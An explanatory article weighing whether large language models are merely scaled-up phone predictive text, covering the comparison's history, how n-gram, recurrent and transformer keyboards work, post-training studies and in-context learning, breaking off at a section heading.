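# Are large language models just a bigger version of phone predictive text?

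## The comparison and where it came from

Predictive text is the phone keyboard feature that suggests the next word based on what the user has typed. According to Scientific American, the suggestions usually appear as three words just above the keys. Since about 2019, people have used predictive text to explain large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. According to this comparison, a chatbot also supplies one word after another and differs only in being far better at it.

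Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, professors at the University of Washington, teach a clear version of the comparison in *Autocomplete in Overdrive*, the first lesson of their 2025 online course *The Bullshit Machines*. They ask readers to finish a sentence in which a horse and a cow have eaten their fill of grass and return home to the... Most people say "barn", and so does ChatGPT. They write that LLMs are "autocomplete systems—like the one you use when texting", vastly more powerful than the iPhone's but similar in principle.

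In their lesson, Bergstrom and West credit the abilities of LLMs to a 2017 network design called the transformer, terabytes of training text and recent computing power. They also describe a second stage of training in which human feedback shapes the model's answers, and they concede that chatbots could not hold a conversation so well if they were "merely text prediction systems". Their closing principle leaves out most of this detail: LLMs are predictive text generators, and nobody should assume they can reason logically.

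### How a language model writes

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on the text so far. Tokens are usually words or parts of words. Melanie Mitchell (2019), in *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?*, gives the example "When it's cold outside, my car has trouble ____". A decent model gives "starting" a high probability and "frisbee" a very low one.

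At this point, the model outputs a list of numbers that add up to 1, one for each token in its vocabulary. In an invented example, "starting" might get 0.7, "with" 0.04 and "frisbee" 0.0000001. This list is a probability distribution, usually written p(next token | text so far), where the bar means "given". Producing it is called next-token prediction.

The program produces the numbers by turning the words into lists of numbers and passing those lists through many layers of calculation. Each layer's calculation depends on the model's parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI's GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, and its successor, GPT-3, has 175 billion.

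Training starts with the parameters at random values, so the first predictions are worthless. The training program gives the model a stretch of text with the last word hidden, and the model assigns a probability to each possible word. The program then adjusts the parameters so that the actual word would have received a slightly higher probability. Repeating this over a very large body of text is called pretraining. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers.

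To write, a model needs a loop around the prediction:

1. The program computes the distribution for the next token.
2. It picks one token, typically at random but in proportion to the probabilities.
3. It adds that token to the end of the text.
4. It goes back to step 1 with the longer text, and stops when it picks a special stop symbol.

So "my car has trouble" becomes "my car has trouble starting", and the model now predicts what follows "starting". Because step 2 involves chance, the same prompt can produce different texts. Mitchell had to run a reduced version of GPT-2 several times on one prompt before it produced something coherent.

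A phone keyboard does step 1 and leaves step 2 to the user. Anyone who keeps tapping the suggestions is running the loop by hand, which is probably why the comparison occurs to people so easily.

### From 2019 to ChatGPT

Text prediction began long before phones used it. James Gleick, in his 2025 review *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists, Tireless Bullshitters, and Persuasive Imposters*, traces today's chatbots to a 1950 experiment by Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory. Mitchell recalls Stu-Bot, a program that a young researcher at the Santa Fe Institute wrote as a joke in the mid-1990s. It used a table of how often one word followed another in a colleague's papers to generate new titles in the colleague's style. The titles were plausible, but anything longer turned to nonsense after several words.

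The comparison with everyday typing aids took hold when OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. OpenAI wrote in the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), that GPT-2 "was trained simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI meant this as a boast, because the model could also summarise, translate and answer questions to some degree without any training aimed at those tasks.

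Journalists then drew comparisons with software their readers had used. In *The Next Word*, a New Yorker article of 14 October 2019, John Seabrook called GPT-2 "a kind of supercharged version of Smart Compose", the Gmail feature launched in May 2018 that offers to finish the user's sentence. Smart Compose resembled GPT-2 more than a simple word-counting keyboard would have, because both were built with deep learning, a broad family of methods. Seabrook also described spell-checkers and auto-correctors as "limited applications" of predictive text.

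By then, the reverse comparison, of keyboard prediction to a language model, was already in print. In April 2019 The Pudding (2019), a site of visual essays, showed readers how to build a keyboard-style word predictor from celebrities' tweets and called the result "a very simple statistical language model".

Parse.ly's company blog post *Language Models are Changing Everything* explicitly compares GPT-2 with the predictive text on a phone. It opens with a joke that your phone's predictive text function will destroy the world. The post is undated, but it treats GPT-2 as the newest model and one that OpenAI was still holding back. OpenAI released the full version in November 2019, according to Strategic Finance's *The promise and danger of synthetic text*, so the post most likely comes from earlier that year.

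The author uses the comparison with phones to show how far a simple idea can go, which is surprising given how the comparison was used later. Predicting the next word well takes more than grammar. To complete "After I fell in the water, my clothes were all ____", a model needs the fact that water makes things wet, and to name the largest American political party of 1870, it needs history. A good enough predictor must therefore capture a lot about the world.

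Coverage of GPT-3 in 2020 still paired the comparison with claims about the model's promise or power. According to Cybernetic Forests' *What Was ChatGPT?*, The Verge called the model both "auto-complete" and a possible first step towards artificial general intelligence. The economist Tyler Cowen (2020) described it as a model "designed to perform autofill", granted that this sounded unglamorous, and called the model surprisingly powerful.

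When ChatGPT arrived in November 2022, its chat window hid the resemblance to predictive text. Users had previously given the model a piece of writing to finish, but now they asked a question and got an answer. Cybernetic Forests treats this as a bigger change than any in the underlying model, and Bergstrom and West call the chat window "a marketing masterstroke" because it hides the autocomplete. Since then, people have mostly used the comparison to make chatbots seem less impressive.

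The origins of the mocking versions are unclear. Mitchell writes in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) that people dismissed early LLMs as "autocomplete on steroids", but does not say who used the phrase first. The origin of "spicy autocomplete" is just as unclear. The related phrase "stochastic parrot" is better documented. Garson O'Toole (2022), who researches the origins of quotations, credits it to the linguist Emily Bender.

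### Who uses it now

Teachers use the comparison to explain LLMs' errors. Bergstrom and West reason that if a model produces text that resembles its training text, its fluency is no sign of accuracy. They add that LLMs lack even "a fundamental sense of truth and falsehood". In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, JPxG similarly warned fellow Wikipedia editors in *LLM demonstration* that these models could not look things up and only continued a sequence with whatever was most likely to come next.

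Critics use the idea behind the comparison, often without mentioning phones, to challenge the AI industry's claims. US congressman Jake Auchincloss said in March 2023 that AI "can't reason about the world. It is a word prediction algorithm" (Morning Consult, *Mistrust and Misunderstanding*, 2023). Tyler Austin Harper made the case at length in The Atlantic on 6 June 2025. He argued that LLMs write by making "statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another", not by thinking (quoted in jsr6720, *ai and the man behind the curtain*). Harper also had a political purpose. He cited a poll in which only 17% of American adults expected AI to make the country better, and he called the public's suspicion "something to build on" (extracts in Slashdot, *'AI Is Not Intelligent'*).

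In everyday talk, the phrase no longer describes how the software works. On 29 November 2026 the newsletter writer alwayscoffee, in *Spicy Autocorrect Is Bullshit*, attacked the singer Alanis Morissette for asking ChatGPT what to say to her children when they were struggling at Christmas. The post even uses "spicy autocorrect" as a verb, meaning to pass off machine text as care. Autocorrect, which fixes the word a person has just typed, is a different feature from predictive text, but the difference doesn't affect the complaint that the words are hollow.

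### The commoner mistake

For most people the keyboard comparison would be news. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults, and Punya Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, reanalysed the data. The pollsters asked what an AI is doing when it responds to a prompt:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
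| Guessing what words should come next, from learned patterns | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| A human in the background writes each answer | 6% |

Experience with chatbots made no difference. Among regular users, 27% chose the word-guessing answer and 44% chose the database one. Mishra worries that people who think chatbots look up their answers will trust the output too much. This is a fair worry, since only 51% of respondents knew that these systems make things up.

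Against that background the comparison is useful, because a person who thinks of a chatbot as a very good keyboard will at least expect it to be wrong sometimes. The belief that chatbots look up their answers is no longer entirely wrong, though, since many can now search the web before they reply. *What Is A Search Engine?* describes how many people corrected the novelist Ann Leckie when she posted in 2025 that ChatGPT "is not a search engine". Mishra's poll also scores "guessing what words should come next" as the correct answer, which the comparison's opponents dispute.

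### The charge of misinformation

The journalist Kelsey Piper made the sharpest attack, mainly on Harper, in a 2026 article for The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*. Piper calls the claim that AIs merely predict the next word "highbrow misinformation". The philosopher Joseph Heath coined the term for statements about climate change that circulate among well-informed readers and mislead them, despite seldom being strictly false.

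Piper argues that next-token prediction is only the first stage of training, and that later training to follow instructions and give preferred answers produces most of the behaviour people see. Piper's example is GPT-2, which has had no such later training and rambles when asked a question. Piper also points to what the models can do. While Piper was working on the article, Anthropic's Claude was rewriting parts of a video game, and it found and fixed a crash from a screenshot of the error message. Piper thinks a reader who has absorbed "it just guesses words" will be badly unprepared for that.

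A reader replied below the article that Piper had it backwards, arguing that every LLM is a next-token predictor at every stage and that later training only shifts the probabilities. The two are partly talking about different things. The reader is describing the form of the output, which remains a distribution over tokens after any amount of further training, while Piper is describing what determines the probabilities in that distribution. Both can be right, in which case the mistake is to say that an LLM is "merely" a next-token predictor.

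Bergstrom and West do better than Harper because they tell their students about the later training. But Heath complained about accurate statements that appear deep in a text whose framing suggests something else. The same complaint could be made about Bergstrom and West's lesson, which mentions human feedback halfway down and ends on "LLMs are predictive text generators".

### Three claims in one

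Much of the quarrel comes from packing three separate claims into one comparison.

The **task claim** is that keyboards and LLMs do the same job, predicting the next piece of text. The **size claim** is that an LLM is the same kind of machine as the keyboard, only larger. Whether that is true depends on the keyboard. Simon Willison reports in *A look at Apple's new Transformer-powered predictive text model* that a recent iPhone's keyboard appears to use a small model in the style of GPT-2. Older designs were quite different. The **limits claim** is that an LLM therefore cannot reason, plan or understand.

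The table sorts the statements quoted above, and not everything these people have written.

| Who | Task claim | Size claim | Limits claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, about GPT-2's training | No | No |
| The Pudding | Yes | No | No |
| Seabrook | Yes | Yes, for Smart Compose | No |
| Parse.ly | Yes | Yes; the phone has "a much weaker model" | No, argues the opposite |
| The Verge | Yes | No | No |
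| Cowen | Yes | No | No |
| JPxG | Yes | No | Only that it cannot look things up |
| Auchincloss | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bergstrom and West | Yes | In part; they add the transformer and human feedback | Yes |
| Harper | Yes | No | Yes |
| alwayscoffee | Implied | Implied | Yes, about care more than reasoning |
| Piper | Rejects it for finished chatbots | Not addressed | Rejects it |

A Parse.ly writer and Auchincloss both start from the claim that a language model predicts the next word, but they reach opposite conclusions. One holds that good prediction requires knowledge of the world, the other that a predictor cannot reason about the world. The shared claim doesn't settle who is right. Concluding from it that a model cannot reason requires a further premise about what a machine can do while making a prediction, and people who draw that conclusion rarely state one.

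## How phone keyboards and language models are built

Phone makers have built predictive text in three different ways: with tables of word counts, with small recurrent networks and with small transformers. The size claim may fit some of these designs and not others. An invented sentence helps to compare them:

*Maria left her violin on the train, so she rang the lost property office and asked if anyone had handed in a ...*

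Most people would write "violin". Eighteen words separate the gap from the only word that gives the answer away.

### Keyboards that count

Until about 2018, Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, took its next-word suggestions from an n-gram model, a language model that predicts from counts of short word sequences. Stu-Bot, the joke title generator from the 1990s, worked the same way with sequences of two words. Mitchell does the arithmetic on one sentence by Stuart Kauffman, the colleague whose titles it imitated. In that sentence "the" occurs five times. "Laws" follows it twice, and "capacity", "new" and "emergence" follow it once each. So:

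P(laws | the) = count("the laws") / count("the") = 2/5

The other three words get 1/5 each, and every other word in the language gets zero. Choosing one word after another from such a table can produce "The Laws Governing the Capacity to Evolve", a plausible title that Kauffman's sentence doesn't contain.

Gboard's table held sequences of up to five words, so it predicted each word from at most the previous four. *Mobile Keyboard Input Decoding with Finite-State Transducers* (Ouyang, Rybach and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program finds the longest stored sequence that matches the end of the user's text and collects the most likely words to follow it. The program also considers shorter matches, which is called backing off. For Maria's sentence, the longest usable context is "had handed in a". That context doesn't include the violin, so the program can only suggest the things people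 most often hand in.

Besides suggesting words, a phone keyboard also has to work out what the user meant to type from inaccurate taps, a task with no counterpart in a chatbot. Ouyang and colleagues cite an error rate of 8 to 9% per letter for typing on a touchscreen. The keyboard combines its word probabilities with the position of each tap to correct these errors. If someone types "food luck", the second word is good evidence that the first should have been "good".

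In *Federated Learning of N-gram Language Models* (2019), Chen, Suresh and colleagues at Google limited their keyboard models to 1.5 million n-grams and about ten megabytes, and a key press had to produce a visible response within about 20 milliseconds. N-gram models suit those limits because looking up stored counts takes almost no time. In *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (2025), a study of typing aids for people who cannot speak, an n-gram model predicted the next character in 0.1 milliseconds. A method using a neural network with 350 million parameters took 79 milliseconds on a data-centre chip.

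### Why a bigger table is not enough

Storing longer sequences could help with the example of Maria's violin, but no collection of text would contain all the possible sequences. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000^5, or 10^20, possible five-word contexts. Five trillion words of text could cover at most one in 20 million of them. That figure exaggerates the problem because most of those contexts are gibberish that nobody will ever type, but people still type contexts that the collected text doesn't contain.

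In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built an n-gram model from five trillion tokens, which is on the scale of an LLM's training data. It was the largest n-gram model built at that point. An ordinary table of five-token sequences would have needed 28 terabytes for just 1.4 trillion tokens, so they stored the text itself with a sorted index of every position in it. For each prediction, the program finds the longest sequence at the end of the prompt that also occurs in the text, and counts which tokens came next.

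They tested accuracy with a smaller collection of 360 billion tokens, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test material. They counted a prediction as correct if the model gave the real next token a probability above one half. The unlimited model got 47% right, against 29% for a five-token model built from the same text. When it found a match of 15 tokens or more, it was right over 75% of the time. Most matches were shorter, with a median of six tokens, which would not reach back to Maria's violin.

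Predicting 47% of tokens correctly from counting alone is impressive, but many of those tokens were easy. The model was good at finishing a long word such as "hippopotamus" or a familiar name once it had the first letters, but poor at predicting the first token of a name, which required recalling a fact. Liu and colleagues also blended the counts into neural models. This improved the predictions of even a 70-billion-parameter model, so the counts evidently contain information that neural models don't capture. When the blend generated text freely, however, it sometimes made "odd mistakes", such as an irrelevant token that sent the rest of the text off course.

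The study of typing aids shows that making an n-gram table 70 times larger can improve its predictions very little. The full model had 5 billion parameters, over three times as many as GPT-2, and filled 30 gigabytes. When the researchers pruned it to 71 million parameters, its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next character, rose only from 2.53 to 2.60. A small loss is to be expected, because pruning removes the least useful entries first.

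An n-gram table treats every sequence as unrelated to every other, so a thousand examples of "handed in a violin" leave the count for "handed in a cello" at zero. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (Abouelenin, Abdelrehim and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft moved its SwiftKey keyboard from n-grams to neural networks in some languages partly because of this limitation.

### Keyboards with a running state

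Google made the same change for Gboard's suggestions in 2018, using a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and updates a fixed-size set of numbers after each. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2023 design, which has one recurrent layer of 670 units. For next-word suggestions, it has a vocabulary of 10,000 to 20,000 words and 2.4 to 4.4 million parameters.

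Most of those parameters belong to the vocabulary. Each word has one list of 96 numbers for reading it and another for predicting it, so 10,000 words take up 1.92 million parameters. That leaves about half a million for everything else.

The 670 units hold the running state, which is all that the network retains of the earlier text. With each new word, the network calculates a candidate value for every unit, and a number f between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old value to keep. Ro, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Language Model Architectures for Differentially Private Federated Learning*, write out the equations. In simplified form, the central one is:

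new value = f × old value + (1 − f) × candidate

Suppose a unit holds 0.8, f is 0.9 and the candidate is −0.5. The new value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.67. The network computes f from the current word and its existing state, using parameters set in training, so it can keep some information and drop the rest. It then uses the updated state to compute a probability for each word in the vocabulary.

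In principle, "violin" can now influence the prediction, but its effect has to last through eighteen updates. If f stayed at 0.9 throughout, 15% of the original value would remain at the gap. Training can push f closer to 1 for information worth keeping. Even so, everything has to fit into the same 670 numbers, whether the user has typed three words or three hundred.

This seldom matters on a phone, where people write short sentences. *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (Hard, Kiddon and colleagues, 2018) reports that the sentences Google collected to train its first recurrent model averaged 4.1 words. It also compares that network with the older counting model, and the network's better predictions came from a different design with hardly any increase in size. The counting model stored 1.25 million n-grams, and the network had 1.4 million parameters. On text from Gboard users,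 the top suggestion was right 13.0% of the time with the counting model and 16.5% with the network, even though the counting model had a vocabulary 16 times larger and extra data from the user's own history and contacts.

Gboard kept a count-based model for longer in the part that interprets taps. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Search Space in Gboard Decoder*, replaced that model with a recurrent network of 6.4 million parameters. In live tests, the share of words that users had to change fell by 0.26% to 1.19%, depending on the language. The gain was small, but Google had been tuning the old system for a decade.

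### Inside a transformer

LLMs use the transformer, a design in which each position in the text can draw directly on any earlier position. Maria's sentence shows how this works if we count each word as one token.

The model first looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. An embedding has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 1,600 in the largest. Training tends to give similar embeddings to words that people use in similar ways, so what the model learns about violins partly carries over to cellos. Gboard's recurrent network uses embeddings too, but a count table does not. The transformer also adds numbers that mark each token's position, because the next step would otherwise ignore word order.

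That next step is attention. Take the final "a", the position from which the model must predict the missing word. The model multiplies the list at "a" by a grid of learned numbers to get a new list, the query. It multiplies the list at each token up to that point by a different grid to get a key for each. To score an earlier token, it multiplies the query and that token's key entry by entry and adds up the results. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

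weights = softmax(query · keys)

In an invented example that ignores the other words, "violin" scores 4, "train" 2 and "Maria" 1. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, then divides each result by their total to get weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The model uses a third grid to make another list for each token, called the value. It averages the values according to the weights and adds the result to the list at "a". That list started as the embedding of a very common word and now also contains a good deal of information about a violin.

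The model can use "violin" without carrying information about it through eighteen updates. It would do the same calculation if the word were 1,800 words back, provided the text still fit within its maximum length.

A transformer runs several of these attention calculations side by side, each with its own grids, then passes the list at each position through a small network. These steps make up one block, and the model stacks many blocks, each working on the lists that the previous one produced. After the first block, the list at "violin" may already include information from "left" and "train", so a later block can use the fact that the violin is lost as well as the word itself. The design makes this possible, but researchers have to look inside a trained model to find out whether it really works that way.

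After the last block, the model compares the list of numbers at "a" with every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. If training has gone well, "violin" gets one of the highest probabilities.

A transformer has more earlier positions to compare with each new word, while a recurrent network does the same amount of work each time. Zhang and colleagues say computing power and memory are the main obstacles to using a transformer in Gboard's system for interpreting taps, where they expect a limit of 10 million parameters.

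### The transformer in the iPhone keyboard

The evidence so far favours the view that LLMs are not just a bigger version of phone predictive text. Older keyboards count words or keep a running state, and LLMs do neither. Apple's keyboard complicates this argument.

In June 2023 Apple announced a transformer language model for typing on the iPhone, which Fortune (2023) described as similar to the one behind ChatGPT. Jack Cook, whose account Willison passed on, searched through a test version of Apple's Mac software that September. Cook found a vocabulary of 15,000 tokens, including 100 emojis, and a network that seemed to have the same four parts as GPT-2: embeddings, position markers, a stack of blocks and an output layer. Many of the layers had "gpt2" in their names. The network had 6 blocks, compared with 12 in the smallest GPT-2, and Cook calculated from the layer sizes that it had about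 34 million parameters. Apple has not confirmed these findings, and Cook could not fully take the model apart, but the layer names and matching structure are strong evidence that its design is based on GPT-2.

Cook also had the model write text by repeatedly accepting its top suggestion. Starting from "Today", it produced "Today is the day of the day and the day of the week". Given the same word, the largest GPT-2, which is about 45 times bigger, began a believable news report about a lawsuit against the city of Chicago. The two models were trained on different text, so size may not explain the whole difference. The comparison is still good evidence for the claim about size, because the models share a design and the larger one wrote much better text.

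Other companies have been slower to switch. Abouelenin and colleagues built a four-block transformer of about 6 megabytes for SwiftKey, in the style of GPT-2. During training, it predicted text clearly better than a recurrent network of the same size. With real users, the difference from SwiftKey's existing recurrent model was small, because the keyboard also learns each person's habits, which soon outweigh the general model. At Google, Ro and colleagues tested both designs on live keyboards. Their best recurrent model, with 9 million parameters, predicted 23.4% of tokens correctly, and their best transformer, with 11 million, predicted 23.2%. The test used sequences of at most 20 tokens, so the transformer had little chance to benefit from its ability to use distant context.

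Google kept the recurrent design. Xu and Zhang (July 2025) wrote in *Synthetic and federated* that Gboard uses small language models for next-word prediction, sliding input and sentence completion, and LLMs for proofreading. Google now uses imitation phone chats written by LLMs in the small models' early training. Before their final training on what users type, small models trained on these chats had next-word accuracy 22.8% higher, in relative terms, than those trained on ordinary web text.

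### How much bigger

The parameter counts give a sense of the distance. GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, is the yardstick here because OpenAI published its size.

| Model | Design | Parameters | GPT-3 is bigger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard suggestions, 2018 | Recurrent | 1.4 million | 125,000 times |
| Gboard suggestions, 2023, smallest | Recurrent | 2.4 million | 73,000 times |
| Gboard tap reading, 2024 | Recurrent | 6.4 million | 27,000 times |
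| Apple keyboard, 2023 | Transformer | 34 million | 5,100 times |
| GPT-2, smallest | Transformer | 117 million | 1,500 times |
| GPT-2, largest | Transformer | 1.5 billion | 110 times |

Apple also has a general-purpose model that runs on its own devices. According to *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile*, it is a transformer with 3 billion parameters, nearly 90 times as many as the keyboard model has.

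The claim that large language models are just a bigger version of phone predictive text is false for keyboards that predict by counting. Liu and colleagues built a bigger version of that kind of model, and the result was a very good index of existing text. The claim is about half right for Gboard's recurrent models, which are neural networks with embeddings and learn by predicting the next word, as an LLM does in pretraining. But they compress the earlier text into a fixed set of numbers, and adding parameters would not give them attention.

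Calling a language model a bigger version of Apple's predictive text is accurate if the model is a base model, meaning one that has only been pretrained. GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 were base models. The description fits GPT-3's design, but at 5,100 times the size, GPT-3 can also do new things, such as pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

Today's chatbots have also gone through post-training, the later training in following instructions that Piper stresses. Keyboard models often get a second round of training too. In that round, SwiftKey's transformer was again trained to predict the next word, this time on what people type into their phones.

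## What models do when they are tested

Chatbot companies use post-training for more than extra practice at predicting the next word. A model that has had no post-training shows how much difference it makes.

Piper tested the GPT-2 base model for The Argument by installing it on a laptop and typing "who was the president in 1880". The answer is Rutherford B. Hayes. GPT-2 continued the sentence with "and the first president ever to resign under fire", followed by an invented election to Congress. When Piper added a request to answer in iambic pentameter, GPT-2 treated the request as more text to continue and produced rambling text about a Mrs Taylor. In the text GPT-2 learned from, answers don't usually follow questions.

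Piper admits that GPT-2 is a weak predictor. Its rambling could be due to its size, which is tiny by today's standards, or to its lack of post-training. An earlier experiment at OpenAI had separated these two explanations.

### Smaller but preferred

In 2022 OpenAI turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

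1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 of these examples.
2. Contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their rankings.
3. GPT-3 wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

Step 1 is still next-token prediction, on better text. Step 3 is reinforcement learning, which trains the model on a score for its own output. The score applies to the whole answer, and there is no human-written answer for the model to match.

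When contractors then compared the results, they preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which has the same architecture but 175 billion parameters. Greater size therefore cannot explain this preference. When the two models were the same size, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

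These are mostly measures of usefulness. That people prefer a 1.3-billion-parameter model's answers to GPT-3's doesn't mean it contains more knowledge. The training even lowered scores on some standard language tests until the team adjusted the method. Whether post-training can also make a model better at hard problems is a separate question.

### Rewards for right answers

For mathematics and programming, a reward model is unnecessary because a program can check the answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this kind of reinforcement learning on its own base model, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. For each question, the model, called R1-Zero, wrote 16 attempts. A program gave each attempt a reward for a correct final answer and another for the right layout. Training then used the reward relative to the rest of the group:

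advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and leaving aside the reward for layout, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, without anyone showing the model how to solve the problem.

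DeepSeek tested R1-Zero on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students. Its score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and to 86.7% when it could answer each question several times and submit the most common result. That is well above the average human competitor's score. Its answers also grew much longer during training, and it checked its own steps more often. Some of the gain may come from learning to present an answer properly, which base models often fail to do, but that is unlikely to explain a rise of 62 points.

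After this training, R1-Zero's probabilities no longer estimate how a person's text would continue. They reflect which tokens led to correct answers.

### Does post-training only shift the probabilities?

The reader who objected to Piper's article said that post-training only shifts the probabilities, and that almost all the information is already in the base model. The first claim is true of anything a language model could learn, so it can't settle much. The second can be tested, because if a base model already has the ability, it should also find the right answer when given enough attempts.

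Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, it will usually seem unable to solve it when tested once, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts.

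Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions solved more problems when given a single attempt at each, but the base models matched and then exceeded them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On a maths benchmark called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. The trained models had become more reliable on problems the base models could already solve, but had lost some of the rarer solutions.

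This is good evidence for the reader's view, but it counts against the claim about limits. The base models in the maths tests had learned only to predict text, yet they could write correct solutions to competition problems. Yue and colleagues checked by hand 25 very hard problems that a base model had solved, and found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of them. If post-training adds nothing, then next-token prediction alone produced that reasoning.

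Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) dispute the result itself. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, they argue that a base model given many attempts has more chances to reach the right number by bad reasoning. When they counted an attempt as a success only if the reasoning was right too, the trained model led at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Another language model judged the reasoning, and they checked some of its judgments by hand. Lucky guesses can't be the whole explanation for Yue and colleagues' result, though, because they found the same pattern in programming, where it is almost impossible to pass all the tests by luck.

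*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) is a more direct challenge. The researchers wrote puzzles based on an old Flash game about sorting robots, in a programming language they invented, so no model could have seen the solutions. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of them in 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help because, in the formula above, if all attempts fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The researchers therefore began by giving partial credit for each test a program passed, and later gave credit only to programs that passed every test. For about 450 steps, the model solved less than 1% of the puzzles. Then its score rose sharply to nearly 100%. The model had already been through instruction training, so this isn't a clean comparison with a base model, but for practical purposes the ability was new.

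Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems so they could control exactly what pretraining covered. The models first learned problems of 2 to 10 arithmetic steps. On these problems, reinforcement learning raised the score for one attempt but not for 128. Training on slightly longer problems, of 11 to 14 steps, raised the 128-attempt score even on problems of 15 to 20 steps, which the base model almost never solved. Yue and colleagues may have found little new ability because school mathematics is so common online that pretraining had already covered it. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) similarly reports that reinforcement learning produced new combinations of skills only when the model already had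 the separate skills.

Ordinary reinforcement learning still looks limited in the 2026 experiments. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average score at 256 attempts by half a point. Their own method raised it by 9.8 points, but needed some solutions written by a teacher.

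Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked at which tokens the training changes. They let a small base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems and replaced a token only where a trained version of the same model preferred a different one, which was at about 4% of positions. The base model alone scored 10.0%, the trained model 19.3% and the base model with replacements 18.4%, so the replacements recovered about nine tenths of the gain from training. Making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered about a third.

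So post-training can shift very few probabilities and still have a large effect, because each token changes what the model writes next. The replacements made the base model's solutions nearly twice as long. The replacements also had to come at the right moments. When the researchers inserted the word "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate how the trained model checks itself, the score fell to 4.5%.

These studies suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at using the abilities it already has, but can add new ones when the problems are just beyond what the model can already do. None of the studies tested a model close in size to today's best, which may have had far more of this training.

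### Learning from the prompt

Post-training changes a model's parameters. LLMs can also pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their parameters. This is called in-context learning.

A model may learn from the examples it is given, or it may just recognise a familiar task. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) describes a test of this. The researchers gave models examples of tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive or negative, but reversed all the labels, so that glowing reviews were labelled "negative". They then asked for the label of a new review and compared the model's answer with the correct, unreversed label. A model would keep its usual score if it ignored the examples and do worse than chance if it followed them.

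OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% when the examples had normal labels and 22.5% when the labels were reversed. It would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed every answer to match the examples, so it followed them most of the time. Small models barely changed their answers. The original GPT-3's score fell only to about chance, and a version of Google's PaLM trained to follow instructions reversed its answers less readily than plain PaLM. Bigger models were generally better at following the reversed labels, but size was not the only factor.

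Models still have trouble following a prompt that conflicts with what they learned in pretraining. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that other models usually performed significantly worse when the labels in the prompt's examples were reversed than when they were normal.

Phone keyboards also adapt to their users, but by changing stored data. If Maria often types "violin", a counting keyboard raises its count for that word, and the higher count is still there next week. Such a keyboard would learn almost nothing from the reversed film reviews, because a new review rarely repeats the same word sequences. The LLM applies the reversed rule to a review it has never seen, and the effect disappears when the examples are no longer in the prompt. Researchers trace part of this ability to components called induction heads, which continue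 patterns from earlier in the text.

### Sudden jumps or a smooth climb

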